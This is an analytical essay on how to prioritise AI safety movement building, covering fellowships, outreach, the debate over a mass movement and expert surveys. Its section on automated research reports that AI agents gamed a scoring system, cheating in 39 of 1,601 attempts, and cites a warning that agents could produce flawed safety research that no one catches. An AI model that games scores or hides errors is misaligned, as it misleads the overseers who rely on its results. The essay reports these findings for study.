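# Deciding which movement-building work to prioritise in AI safety

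## What movement building is and why its priorities are unclear

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes. Movement building is work that increases the number, effectiveness or coordination of the people involved in that effort, and it includes outreach to the public. Direct work, also called object-level work, addresses the risk itself through research on how AI models behave, engineering that makes them safer, and policy that governs their use. Field-building is the part of movement building that recruits, trains and supports skilled workers such as researchers, policy staff and managers. For example, a video that persuades voters to worry about AI is movement building but not field-building.

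Some activities are both movement building and direct work. An academic may spend most of the week on research and still train dozens of students. SB-1047, a California bill on AI safety, was direct policy work, but it probably also introduced many policymakers to the subject, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

The table gives one example of each main type of movement building. Most come from that guide and from *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026), an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads the MATS fellowship, says it has supported 446 researchers.

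| Type | Example | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Course | BlueDot Impact | Teaches AI safety online and helps students find work in the field |
| Research fellowship | MATS | Pairs new researchers with mentors; offices in Berkeley and London |
| Student group | Harvard's AI Safety Student Team | Runs reading groups and retreats where students meet working researchers |
| Office space | Constellation, in Berkeley | Houses safety organisations and individual researchers, and runs fellowships |
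| Career advice | 80,000 Hours | Talks people through their options and introduces them to others in the field |
| Grantmaking | Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | Gave over $150 million in 2025 through its capacity-building team |
| Public communication | AI in Context, a video project | Explains AI risk to large audiences |

The usual argument for this work is that it multiplies your impact. In Bergal's version, if you spend a little time persuading an equally talented friend to do direct work for life, instead of spending that time on direct work yourself, you nearly double your impact. Bergal adds that this depends on how good your own direct work would have been and how easily you can persuade people as talented as you are.

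The value of a programme also depends on its counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. BlueDot has a staff of seven, and its courses have reached over 7,000 people, close to 1,000 of whom now work full time in AI safety. Some of them would have joined the field anyway. 80,000 Hours supposes that the courses made each of them around 10% more likely to join, and so credits BlueDot with the equivalent of nearly 100 careers, about 14 per member of staff. The 10% is an illustration, and nobody measured it. If the figure were 1%, the total would be about 10 careers, or 1.4 per member of staff.

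Marginal value is what the next dollar, hour or person adds, as opposed to the average so far. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy drew thousands of applications for one round of its three-month policy fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied when it was hiring someone to help run the fellowship at the same time. One more capable organiser would have added a lot, while one more typical fellowship applicant added very little, and you could not have learned this from the fellowship's past record.

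Neglectedness is how few people or resources a task has compared with what it could use. It matters because the next person usually adds more where few people work. A commenter on Bergal's essay illustrated this with invented numbers. If 10,000 researchers make AI more capable and 1,000 make it safer, a fellowship that sends 500 graduates to each side lowers the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. The fellowship has then helped even though half its graduates work on capabilities, but only if the ratio of headcounts is what matters. Another commenter objected that safety techniques which work for now can also speed up AI development, in which case some of the 500 safety graduates should be counted on the capabilities side.

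### Slattery's four groups and three outcomes

Peter Slattery, a university researcher and consultant, faced these questions when he was considering a career in movement building. He asked many people in AI safety what to do. Their vocabulary, opinions and priorities varied so much that he put off taking a role and wrote a series of posts, published from November 2022 to March 2023. *A proposed approach for AI safety movement building* introduces the series. He described himself as a non-expert and wanted corrections. He did not argue for faster recruitment, and he took seriously the warnings that it could do harm.

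Slattery divided the community into four overlapping work groups:

- Strategy looks for overall plans that make a good outcome more likely, and asks questions such as when transformative AI will arrive.
- Governance deals with particular decisions and institutions. A general call to review semiconductor supply chains is strategy; advice that one organisation should not export chips to one country is governance.
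- Technical work studies AI systems and tries to build safer ones.
- Movement building finds out what the community lacks, for example researchers or coordination, and tries to supply it. Slattery compared it to a government's recruitment and operations staff.

One reader thought strategy and governance were a single field and saw no use in separating them. Slattery replied that he was describing the community as he found it, and that much strategy work, such as forecasting AI progress, was not governance.

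Slattery then proposed three outcomes for movement builders to improve: contributors, contributions and coordination. Contributors are the people who contribute positively to AI safety. Contributions are what those people put in, and could be partly measured by hours worked, publications or hires. Coordination is how well the efforts fit together, and could be tested by surveying the heads of organisations on whether they know each other's research agendas. Slattery considered merging contributions and coordination into "productivity", but feared that readers would then think only of a researcher's health, hours and equipment, and overlook whether the researcher had mentors, collaborators and a sound theory of change (a stated chain of steps from an activity to its goal).

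None of these outcomes measures risk. Slattery stressed that having more people who work harder and are better coordinated will achieve nothing if their strategies are bad. In *Please help me sense-check my assumptions*, Slattery (2023) condensed the series into a short list of claims and asked for criticism. Yonatan Cale commented that aiming at a number like "increased contributors" is exactly how movement building becomes harmful by accident. This seems right to me as a warning about targets, but it leaves open whether to count contributors at all.

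### How a young field loses its movement builders

Slattery attributes the confusion partly to AI safety being a young field, with no scientific consensus and few established traditions, so people in it lack common terms. When he asked for comments on his theory, readers replied with "field building", "community building", "funding" and "buying time", and he could not tell which of these overlapped with what he meant. The terms still vary in 2026. 80,000 Hours includes public communication and grantmaking in fieldbuilding, Bergal calls much the same work capacity building, and Slattery used field-building mainly for growing academic and research fields. People who disagree about whether field-building is overrated may therefore have different activities in mind.

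A young field also has few textbooks, so most of its knowledge is unwritten, and even a very able newcomer needs one of its early experts as a guide. Organisers have gaps in their knowledge too. Linda Linsefors, an experienced community builder, told Slattery that she probably knew about half of what was going on in AI safety community building.

People discuss movement building on Facebook, Twitter and Slack, in person, and in the comments of three forums, so their conclusions are hard to find or combine. They also keep the discussion abstract. Slattery, for example, complained of memes in which people expressed concern about outreach without specifying which outreach they meant or what alternative would be acceptable.

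Someone who wants to help therefore hears some credible people recommend a project and others call it a mistake. They learn that the field badly needs people, but also that bad movement building carries serious risks. They struggle to find out which projects suit them, what skills they need, and whether anyone would fund them if they left their job. Direct work, or their current job, offers clearer steps. Slattery concluded that many hold back, which leaves AI safety with fewer contributors, less support for each of them and worse coordination. Most of the people who could clear up the confusion are busy with urgent research or policy work, so nobody is responsible for finding out what the community needs and passing it on.

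He proposes reversing this chain by first developing a shared language, which would make shared understanding possible. That understanding would reduce uncertainty, which would bring in more effective movement builders, many of them part-time. Expert panels would then help to set priorities.

The early links are easy to believe because anyone can look up the conflicting advice. The link from uncertainty to missing movement builders is much weaker. Slattery inferred it from his own experience and from conversations, and did not count the people who turned away. 80,000 Hours reports that good fieldbuilders are still very hard to hire, but its reasons have little to do with vocabulary: the work counts for less on a CV outside AI safety, the median technical role pays better, and there is no standard route in. Cale doubted the remedy of shared language because it seemed premature to settle on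 it before asking experts what they needed, which might be something as mundane as a LaTeX editor.

Linsefors questioned whether agreement on priorities was desirable. A consensus ranking of projects would look to her more like groupthink than wisdom, and she preferred that community builders form their own views and know about each other's projects. She offered Slattery a list of projects but mistakenly linked to a directory of communities. He replied that 54 options was a lot and that he would like to know which were more promising. She corrected the link and conceded that the project list was long too. I think Slattery's reply is fair, because a newcomer with a long, unranked list still has to choose, and forming an independent view of every entry would take longer than most people have.

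### Why the options are hard to compare

Better vocabulary alone would not produce a ranking. Bergal's team has 11 staff and has run surveys of several hundred people, but Bergal still reports having no rigorous method for comparing direct work with capacity building and offers intuitions instead.

Priorities are unclear partly because results arrive late. Marius Hobbhahn was given a copy of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on AI risk, during his first week at university in 2015. He took degrees in cognitive science and computer science, began a PhD in machine learning, received a grant for safety research in 2022, joined MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, a safety organisation. Someone evaluating the book gift in 2018 would have found that he was still a student. Hobbhahn also credits the grants, MATS and several people who encouraged him, so it is unclear how much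 the book contributed. Surveys lag too. The one that Bergal's team ran in 2023 mainly captured effects from 2020 to 2022, and Bergal warns against treating it as current.

Evaluators also have no agreed final measure of impact. They cannot observe how a fellowship changes the probability of a catastrophe, so they count jobs, papers or viewers, and the choice among these can decide the ranking. A commenter on Bergal's essay argued that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research, and that most of it comes from helping others understand what is happening with AI. On that view, a good video may have more impact than a research fellowship, even though a count of papers would give it no credit.

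The effects may also be negative. A programme can steer people into harmful work, misrepresent the main ideas to a broad audience, or put off capable people who have high standards and good alternatives. Reaching more people is therefore not good in itself, because a misleading video does more damage the more people watch it. 80,000 Hours and Bergal both expect the benefits to far outweigh the harms, but they also run or fund this kind of work, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it is hard to survey the people who never got involved.

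Finally, the ranking depends on AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach some decisive level of ability. A programme for schoolchildren may take many years to produce results. One commenter, who expected AI to surpass top human experts in 2028, guessed that perhaps half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year would permanently lag behind AI systems in research ability. This commenter would already give less priority to programmes for beginners. Bergal accepted some of this for high-school students, but had often seen other people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. The disagreement is therefore partly about AI and partly about how fast people learn, and a training programme can measure only the second.

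Priorities also depend on funding forecasts. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, written for an October 2026 strategy summit, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and how exposed safety funders were to such a crash. A course looks better if donations grow, because trained people become scarcer than money, but it may train people whom nobody can afford to hire if donations collapse.

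### The 0.25% estimate

Slattery did put a rough number on how far the community was from its potential. He guessed that probably less than 5% of potentially valuable contributors were working on AI safety, that those people had reached less than 50% of their maximum productivity, and that the community had achieved less than 10% of optimal coordination. He treated the community's total output as the product of the three:

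0.05 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

He called these fuzzy estimates. The 5% came from his belief that the vast majority of suitable people did not know the core arguments or the opportunities, and the other two came from conversations and working alongside safety researchers. Because the estimates are multiplied together, their errors compound. If each is off by a factor of two in the same direction, the answer could be as low as about 0.03% or as high as about 2%.

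Multiplying the three factors relies on strong assumptions. It treats the missing 95% of contributors as equal in value, on average, to the 5% who have already joined, but 80,000 Hours describes talent as heavy-tailed, with top performers considerably more productive than their peers. If the people who joined first held 30% of the total potential value, the same formula would give 1.5%. The formula also treats the three factors as independent, though a larger community is probably harder to coordinate.

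Even if 0.25% were exactly right, we could not use it to rank projects. In the formula, doubling the number of contributors, doubling their productivity and doubling coordination all have the same effect on output. Choosing between them requires knowing what each doubling would cost and which course, grant or office would achieve it, and the estimate includes neither. I read it as Slattery's view that there was a lot of room for improvement.

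The field has grown since then. McAleese (2025), in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, estimated that it had the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, though one reader thought the count was probably too low. If the pool of potential contributors stayed the same size, that growth alone would raise Slattery's 0.25% to about 0.7%, whichever programmes caused it.

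## Where knowledgeable people disagree

### Whether growth helps at all

Slattery's formula counts every new contributor as a gain. Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace closed their Berkeley offices in March 2023 because they no longer believed this. Their organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, runs the discussion forum LessWrong, and it had opened the offices in August 2021 to provide desks and meals for people working on AI risk and related causes. About 500 to 600 people used the offices, which cost roughly $1.4 million a year. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) contains the messages that explained the closure to the people who worked there.

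Habryka reasoned that supporting a whole community is only worth as much as what the community does. He had assumed that people working on AI risk were roughly on track to solve the problem. He had come to doubt this, and the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had been a major funder of the community, strengthened his doubts. His argument about AI goes roughly as follows:

- People worried about AI risk played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and did much of the research that made AI more capable.
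- Some of that was safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Habryka thinks it made language models easier to sell and so drew in investment.
- People who learn how powerful AI could become have tended to speed up its development, when one might have hoped they would hold back.
- Growing the community without much selection therefore probably speeds up AI too, which leaves less time to make it safe.

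He worried that a lot of field-building, including his own, did net harm. He also said he might be biased, because he disliked how professional his surroundings had become, and people in that position often find clever justifications for preferring the old ways.

In a comment on Kidd (2025), *AI safety undervalues founders*, one person described helping the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, recruit at workshops from 2018 to 2020. The commenter's clearest effect was on a participant who at first seemed uninterested in AI safety, then decided to work on it, and a few months later took a job at OpenAI making AI more capable. The commenter still guessed that the workshops did more good than harm.

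Kidd replied that only about 2% of MATS alumni work on capabilities at the leading AI companies, while 22% work on safety at for-profit companies. If the other 98% all do equally useful work, each person in the 2% would have to do 49 times as much harm as a typical alumnus does good for the programme to break even. But Habryka thinks safety staff at the AI companies have come under pressure to understate the risks, and that this has set the field back. If the 22% also count as harmful, the break-even ratio drops from 49 to about 3. How you classify safety jobs at companies therefore matters far more than whether the 2% should be 1% or 3%.

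80,000 Hours argues that harms from fieldbuilding are significantly rarer than benefits. It says that most fieldbuilding just prompts people to think harder about their careers, that people tend to notice when advice doesn't suit them, and that few give up on AI safety after one bad impression. This is a decent answer to the worry that a clumsy organiser will put people off, but a weak one to Habryka, because a single rare event, such as the founding of OpenAI, could outweigh hundreds of good careers.

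The most detailed recent case against growing the field is *What just happened?* by Richard Ngo (2026), who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI. It goes through the history company by company. At OpenAI, safety researchers applied RLHF to language models. Several of them also worked on WebGPT, a model that browsed the internet, partly because a model that can look things up might be more honest. WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch brought many billions of dollars into AI. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and helped start its first large language model. Ngo concludes that promoting the field broadly is no longer defensible.

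Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good dialogue instead. Ngo cites OpenAI's finding that its raters preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained with RLHF to one with 175 billion trained only on examples. That is good evidence that RLHF made a better product, but the argument depends on how many months would have passed before someone outside the safety community did the same thing, which the finding doesn't measure. Even Habryka gave only about a 3% chance, when asked by a commenter on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, that people close to his community had brought AGI (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) forward by more than a decade.

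The second crux is how hard it is to make AI safe. Kidd says that AI companies have been growing two- to threefold a year regardless, and that it is bad if safety talent fails to keep up. Habryka rejects the idea of a race between the two because he doubts that the applied safety work most recruits go into has made much difference. Another commenter thought there was a more than 50% chance that current methods, done well, will produce AI trustworthy enough to take over safety research, and thought even selling safety-related training tasks to AI companies was net positive. People's views on whether growth helps seem to depend on how far they think ordinary safety work will get us.

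Habryka and Pace continued movement building but objected to helping everyone. Lightcone now runs Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley that mostly charges for its services and hosts selected programmes. It has 10 to 20 permanent residents, whereas more than 100 people had near-permanent access to the old offices.

### Many beginners, or fewer senior people and founders

If growth helps, the field still has to decide whom to recruit. Kidd argues that AI safety gives researchers too much status and founders and field-builders too little. Applications to MATS are growing 80% a year from would-be fellows and 120% a year from mentors, but the number of people who end up working in research is growing only 25% a year. Kidd wants the field to grow 10- to 100-fold in eight years. At 25% a year it would grow about sixfold (1.25⁸ ≈ 6), and even tenfold growth would require about 33% a year. He concludes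 that the field mainly lacks training programmes and people who can start organisations. He acknowledges a conflict of interest, since he does both kinds of work.

People disagree about whether the field can recruit beginners widely and select among them later. Kidd says it can, because if outreach attracts many weak candidates, grantmakers and second-stage programmes can keep their standards high and forums can moderate more strictly. He would expect more total impact even if average quality fell.

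Habryka replied that the people you filter out still think they deserve the field's resources, so they learn to look like good candidates, which makes every signal that selectors rely on noisier. He compared this to the pressure on elite universities to lower admission standards and inflate grades.

They then argued about whether this had already happened at MATS, but they were measuring different things. Kidd pointed out that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had all gone up. Habryka answered that you'd expect the acceptance rate to fall if more people were trying to game the selection, and that ratings had probably gone up because more mentors now want only machine learning skill. He thought the median participant had got worse, and that half of the participants couldn't really explain why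 AI might be an existential risk. Kidd thought the claim about half was wrong, but agreed that most mentors now care more about carrying out research than about strategy, which he considers a good thing.

Someone who took part in both the fourth and the eighth round guessed that quality had gone down slightly, though the fourth had more very incompetent people. Another commenter offered a less sinister explanation than gaming: the first rounds drew on people who had cared about AI safety for years, and most of them have now applied. Either explanation would account for the fall in commitment, but tighter selection helps only against gaming, since it can't produce more applicants who have cared for years.

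People also disagree about how much experience founders need. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and MATS mentor, generally recommends founding an AI safety organisation only after some experience in the field, because founders constantly make hard judgement calls without a mentor and often get no clear feedback when those calls are wrong. He is happy for people without this experience to join a co-founder who has it, but struggles to think of successful organisations where nobody had it. Kidd thinks that founding, like research, is best learned by doing. He reminded Nanda that Nanda himself had little mentoring experience when MATS first approached him.

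I think Habryka's version of Nanda's point is the strongest argument on this side. An ordinary start-up can begin with a bad plan because customers will correct it. AI safety has no such customers, or has the wrong ones, so founders of safety organisations need their own understanding of the problem. Habryka expects that many young founders would end up selling training tasks to AI companies because that pays. Kidd knew of only two companies doing this that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that he thought promoted AI safety. Habryka answered that the business had only recently become very profitable and that many more companies would follow.

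People disagree less about managers. 80,000 Hours says that AI safety has a lot of early-career people and few seasoned managers, so experienced staff sometimes have to manage even when they would be more useful doing something else. If so, each new beginner takes up some of a senior person's time, which a count of contributors leaves out. But 80,000 Hours has seen many student organisers do well in other fieldbuilding jobs, so youth alone doesn't rule someone out.

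Recruiting more senior people may not be enough. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were making substantial efforts to enter the field, and with 7 organisation leaders and talent specialists. If capable people like these are already looking for a way in, more outreach to professionals will mostly add to the number waiting, and it would be more useful to help organisations assess and hire them. However, we can't estimate from 18 interviews how many people are waiting or how many of them are a good fit.

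### An expert field or a public movement

For about a decade, donors mostly paid for research, training and quiet advice to officials. Some organisations now try to reach the general public. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, pays popular video makers to cover AI risk. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that there was a "massive awareness gap with the public".

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that funders should stay well away from building a popular movement.

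The first is accuracy. Nobody knows yet which policies will work in the long run, and the right ones change as the technology does. A movement that had formed around pausing AI at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed threshold for computing power used in training, would now be stuck with an unworkable demand. Experts can switch to a better policy in a week, but supporters of a mass campaign tend to see a change of goal as betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling, but there is no comparable figure for the risk of an AI catastrophe.

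Leicht also expects other causes to take over the movement. Most people who dislike AI worry about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, and a large movement would have to recruit them on those grounds. When its leaders had no simple safety demand, the movement would prioritise these concerns instead.

Leicht's last worry is about access and credibility. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike down a proposed ban on state AI laws, and Leicht thinks the opposition persuaded senators because it looked genuine. Officials in the Trump administration already watch where AI safety money goes and readily dismiss advice they can trace to the major funders. If the same funders pay for a movement, officials can dismiss public opinion too, even where no one paid to influence it. Research on environmental protest suggests that radical groups can help moderates, but only when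 the public sees the two as clearly separate, which shared funding makes unlikely.

Leicht instead proposes narrow groups that each speak for a real constituency. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that made progress by backing laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) makes the opposite case. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, told the magazine that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that the organised constituencies that take part will shape the result. Industry is already organised. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by investors and AI executives, claims to have raised $140 million. AI safety can't match this with money or expertise, so it needs votes. A San Francisco protest in March 2026 with explicit demands about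 superintelligence drew at most a couple of hundred people. McCoy thinks that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres would draw far more, and that a small group of unaccountable executives is the common cause of these problems and extinction risk.

Leicht fears that other causes would crowd out extinction risk in a coalition. Transformer counters with a 2025 poll in which extinction risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI. An issue that ranks last may need allies to get onto the agenda at all. But the poll doesn't settle the disagreement, because it measured how much the public worries about extinction risk, not whether a coalition would neglect it.

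The vote on state laws is just as ambiguous. It shows that public opposition can beat the industry, but it is weak evidence that AI safety groups could organise such a victory themselves. Leicht notes that PauseAI, the best-known group campaigning to halt AI development, contributed very little compared with the populist right.

There is some evidence for Leicht's fear about excesses. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, hired the broadcaster John Sherman to run its public engagement and parted ways with him after little more than two weeks, when clips surfaced of him talking about burning down AI labs. Sherman said he regretted the language. In April 2026 police arrested a man for throwing a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group, and PauseAI condemned the attack.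 Transformer argues that organised politics gives angry people an alternative to violence, and that decades of climate activism have produced less violence than one might expect. Two incidents are too few to show whether organising causes more excesses than it prevents.

Supporters of a broad movement also have doubts about it. *The current AI strategic landscape*, a forum essay, warns that AI safety will be in a lot of trouble if it becomes a left-versus-right issue, and says this will almost inevitably happen. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* recommends going to unions, churches and town halls to look for common ground on the concentration of power. But Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion so far among striking screenwriters, residents fighting a data centre and researchers who write about the singularity.

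Answering two factual questions would do the most to narrow this dispute. One is whether officials discount public opinion once they learn that a funder helped to organise it. The other is whether coalitions formed around everyday concerns keep a less popular concern among their demands once bargaining starts. Political scientists could study both in older movements. Leicht offers the example of the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind a single demand but couldn't unite them behind another.

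### Training researchers when AI does more of the research

The value of a research fellowship also depends on how soon AI systems overtake its graduates. Until recently, people argued about this mainly from forecasts, but there is now evidence from an experiment.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to train bad behaviour out of a language model. Two of the three work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. The study covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and could see each other's results. Each of these five repeatedly proposed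 a training method, wrote it up as a short paper, used it to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score.

The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves. On each benchmark it is

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect one. A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method that fails to improve any one of them gets zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and banned the agents from copying the behaviour of stronger models.

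The agents improved the scores on all ten failures. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and a selected method for each failure kept its advantage on models up to 4.7 times larger. The selected methods also did better in almost every case in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

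For comparison, 28 human researchers supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had written a paper on one of the ten and had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average). They had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long at about $4 an hour each would cost around $130, excluding chips, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

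Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison, and they are right not to. The human researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. A researcher who learned this after the first run could have fixed the problem or tried something else. The participants may also have been weaker than the best researchers at leading companies.

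A less prominent result should worry training programmes more. When Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas, these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The complaint about one-shot ideas is weaker here because the agents could revise the human ideas freely. But each run received only one written idea, at the start, so the experiment didn't test what an experienced person adds by checking on the work every few hours.

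The implications for a fellowship depend on which skills it teaches. The agents did well at improving a measurable score through short experiments, which is what many junior research projects involve. Kidd expects AI to replace or supplement much of the work of researchers he calls Iterators, who mainly run experiments, and expects demand to grow for people who manage and support others. 80,000 Hours similarly thinks that social and entrepreneurial skills are hard to automate. A programme that mostly teaches people to run fine-tuning experiments should probably expect its graduates to become less useful soon.

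The experiment provides much less evidence about people who decide which failures matter or who build the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues took the choice of failures and the benchmarks as given. They suggest that humans choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and humans refine what the agents find. They didn't study governance, theory or field-building.

The main argument for continuing to train researchers is that important parts of safety research can't be scored reliably. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) argues that on such tasks AI agents can produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then release a dangerous system while believing it was safe. This could happen even if the agents weren't trying to deceive anyone.

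If humans also miss the errors in AI-written research, training more people to check it only helps if the training makes them better at finding those errors. A programme could test this by planting errors in such research and comparing its graduates with rejected applicants, or better, with applicants turned away by lottery. Without evidence that training helps, "humans will still need to supervise" is a reason to train some people very well, but not to train large numbers.

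Ngo objects to the whole approach of automating safety research because he expects it to speed up AI development. He argues that an AI that is good at safety research will also be good at making AI more capable. If he is right, training people to build such agents has the same problem as the RLHF research did.

### Facts, values and definitions

Better data would narrow some of these disputes. Habryka offered to bet Kidd on how a list of safety start-ups would turn out after five years, with a small panel of trusted people as judges. Bets like this take little effort and make a vague disagreement precise, and more people should make them. Outside researchers could narrow the argument over quality at MATS by interviewing participants from several rounds, using the same strategy questions and technical exercises, without knowing which round each person came from. Other factual questions can't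 be settled with data. No one can rerun the 2010s without the safety community to see when ChatGPT would have appeared, so people will have to act on rough probabilities.

Data won't settle disagreements about values. Ngo says he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He is more confident that people who keep achieving the opposite of their stated goals shouldn't have great power, and he would apply that standard to a community even if its overall effect turned out well. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a programme for people who make videos about AI safety, wants people outside rich countries to have a voice because AI will affect them. That reason applies whether or not including them helps to pass a law. When disagreements are about values, organisations do more good by stating their principles openly, so that donors and recruits can choose between them, than by commissioning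 another survey.

Finally, some people disagree because they define the field differently. One of Habryka's readers guessed that 10–20% of the field was mainly trying to make AI safety look legitimate, and Habryka thought the share was much larger. A third commenter suggested that they had different fields in mind. The reader may have left out people who took a grant and never produced research, as well as most of Anthropic's capabilities staff, while Habryka counted both groups. They could have checked this quickly by listing who they were counting.

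People also use "movement building" to mean different things. Leicht's title suggests that he opposes all of it, but he praises MATS as a career programme and criticises it only for helping to build a popular movement. When Sherman accused him of wanting to keep ordinary people out, Leicht replied that he had no objection to their taking part and opposed only the strategic creation of a movement by funders. Kidd mentions an influential 2022 memo against "mass movement building", but that memo was about diluting the quality of the field. The memo and Leicht's essay can seem to take the same position, although a reader could agree with either one and reject the other. The disagreements would be clearer if people named the activity and the audience, as in "paying video makers to reach American voters".

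## Asking experts what the field needs

Readers who find Kidd and Habryka equally persuasive might want to know what others in the field think. Since late 2022, several organisations have surveyed or interviewed experts about AI safety's priorities, with the main projects drawing between 17 and 107 responses each. The results depend a lot on whom the organisers asked and how they worded the questions.

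### The Meta Coordination Forum surveys

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and AI safety is one of its main causes. Leaders of its community-building organisations meet at the Meta Coordination Forum. For the 2023 forum, Justen, Base and Li of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Redwood Research. Nineteen people answered. Eight worked only on governance, eight only on technical problems, and three on both.

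Respondents said whether they wanted more or less outreach to each group on a list. Justen and colleagues told them to assume the outreach would be good, to take into account that some groups are harder to reach, and to choose "much more" for at most four groups. The limit was a good idea because without it people can ask for more of everything.

Respondents ranked information security experts first, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising PhD students in machine learning. Both the governance and technical groups put information security experts first, but the technical respondents ranked the PhD students equally high, while the governance respondents put current policymakers second. With only eleven people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance.

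Respondents agreed less about timing. They were asked whether the next one to two years were so important that the field should sprint, for example by spending its money quickly, or whether it should pace itself because its influence would stay high for five to ten years. About eight respondents favoured pacing. Four or five thought the next one to two years mattered most for the field in general, and about five thought the next few months mattered most for policy. Those who favoured sprinting cited short AI timelines, a coming summit in Britain and the US election. Those who favoured pacing expected more chances to pass policy later, and thought the field was too immature to use a lot of money well. The summit and the election are long past, so the split is now mainly of historical interest.

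Justen and colleagues asked what share of EA's money and talent should go to AI safety over the next one to two years, telling respondents to assume that the current share was 30%. Answers ranged from about 20% to about 100%. One respondent suggested 25% because the field's current use of extra resources seemed unexciting, but added that the right share might be above 30% if better uses existed. This respondent may care about AI risk as much as the people who answered 50%.

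A majority of respondents agreed that most EA-branded organisations wanting to contribute to AI safety should drop the EA brand. A majority also wanted separate EA and AI safety student groups at the top 20 universities, but respondents were unsure about separate groups at the top 100, or separate offices in cities where EA already has offices. They disagreed on whether EA community builders should promote AI safety more than other EA ideas.

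Justen and colleagues warned that the averages show "what the AI safety experts who are well-known to experienced CEA employees think". This limitation matters most for questions about EA. A majority said that engaging with EA generally improves people's work on AI safety, but CEA is less likely to know experts who believe the opposite.

### What nineteen answers can tell you

Even without any bias in who gets invited, 19 answers leave a lot of room for chance. Suppose that 11 of the 19 agree with a statement, which is 58%. A 95% Wilson interval is a standard way to put a range around a percentage from a small sample. The formula is

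(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share who agree (11/19), n is the number of answers (19) and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. This gives 0.566 ± 0.203, or about 36% to 77%. A majority of the sample could therefore be a minority of the experts it came from. To halve the width of the interval you'd need roughly four times as many answers, which is more than the number of people Justen and colleagues invited.

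A near-unanimous answer is much more reliable. If 18 of the 19 agreed, the interval would run from about 75% to 99%. Small surveys are decent at finding beliefs that almost everyone in a group shares, but bad at distinguishing a narrow majority from a narrow minority.

The calculation also treats the 19 respondents as a random sample from a large population, but they chose whether to answer. Agreement among all 54 people could be anywhere from 20% (11 of 54), if the other 35 all disagreed with the statement, to 85% (46 of 54), if they all agreed. Neither extreme is likely, but an expert who dislikes EA may well be less inclined to fill in a survey from CEA, and the formula can't correct for that.

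### The same forum a year later

The research organisation Rethink Priorities ran the next survey and published the results in January 2025. Twenty-five people responded at the 2024 forum, which had 39 participants according to *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 post event summary*. Most respondents led community-building organisations and were answering about EA as a whole, whereas the 2023 respondents were AI safety experts.

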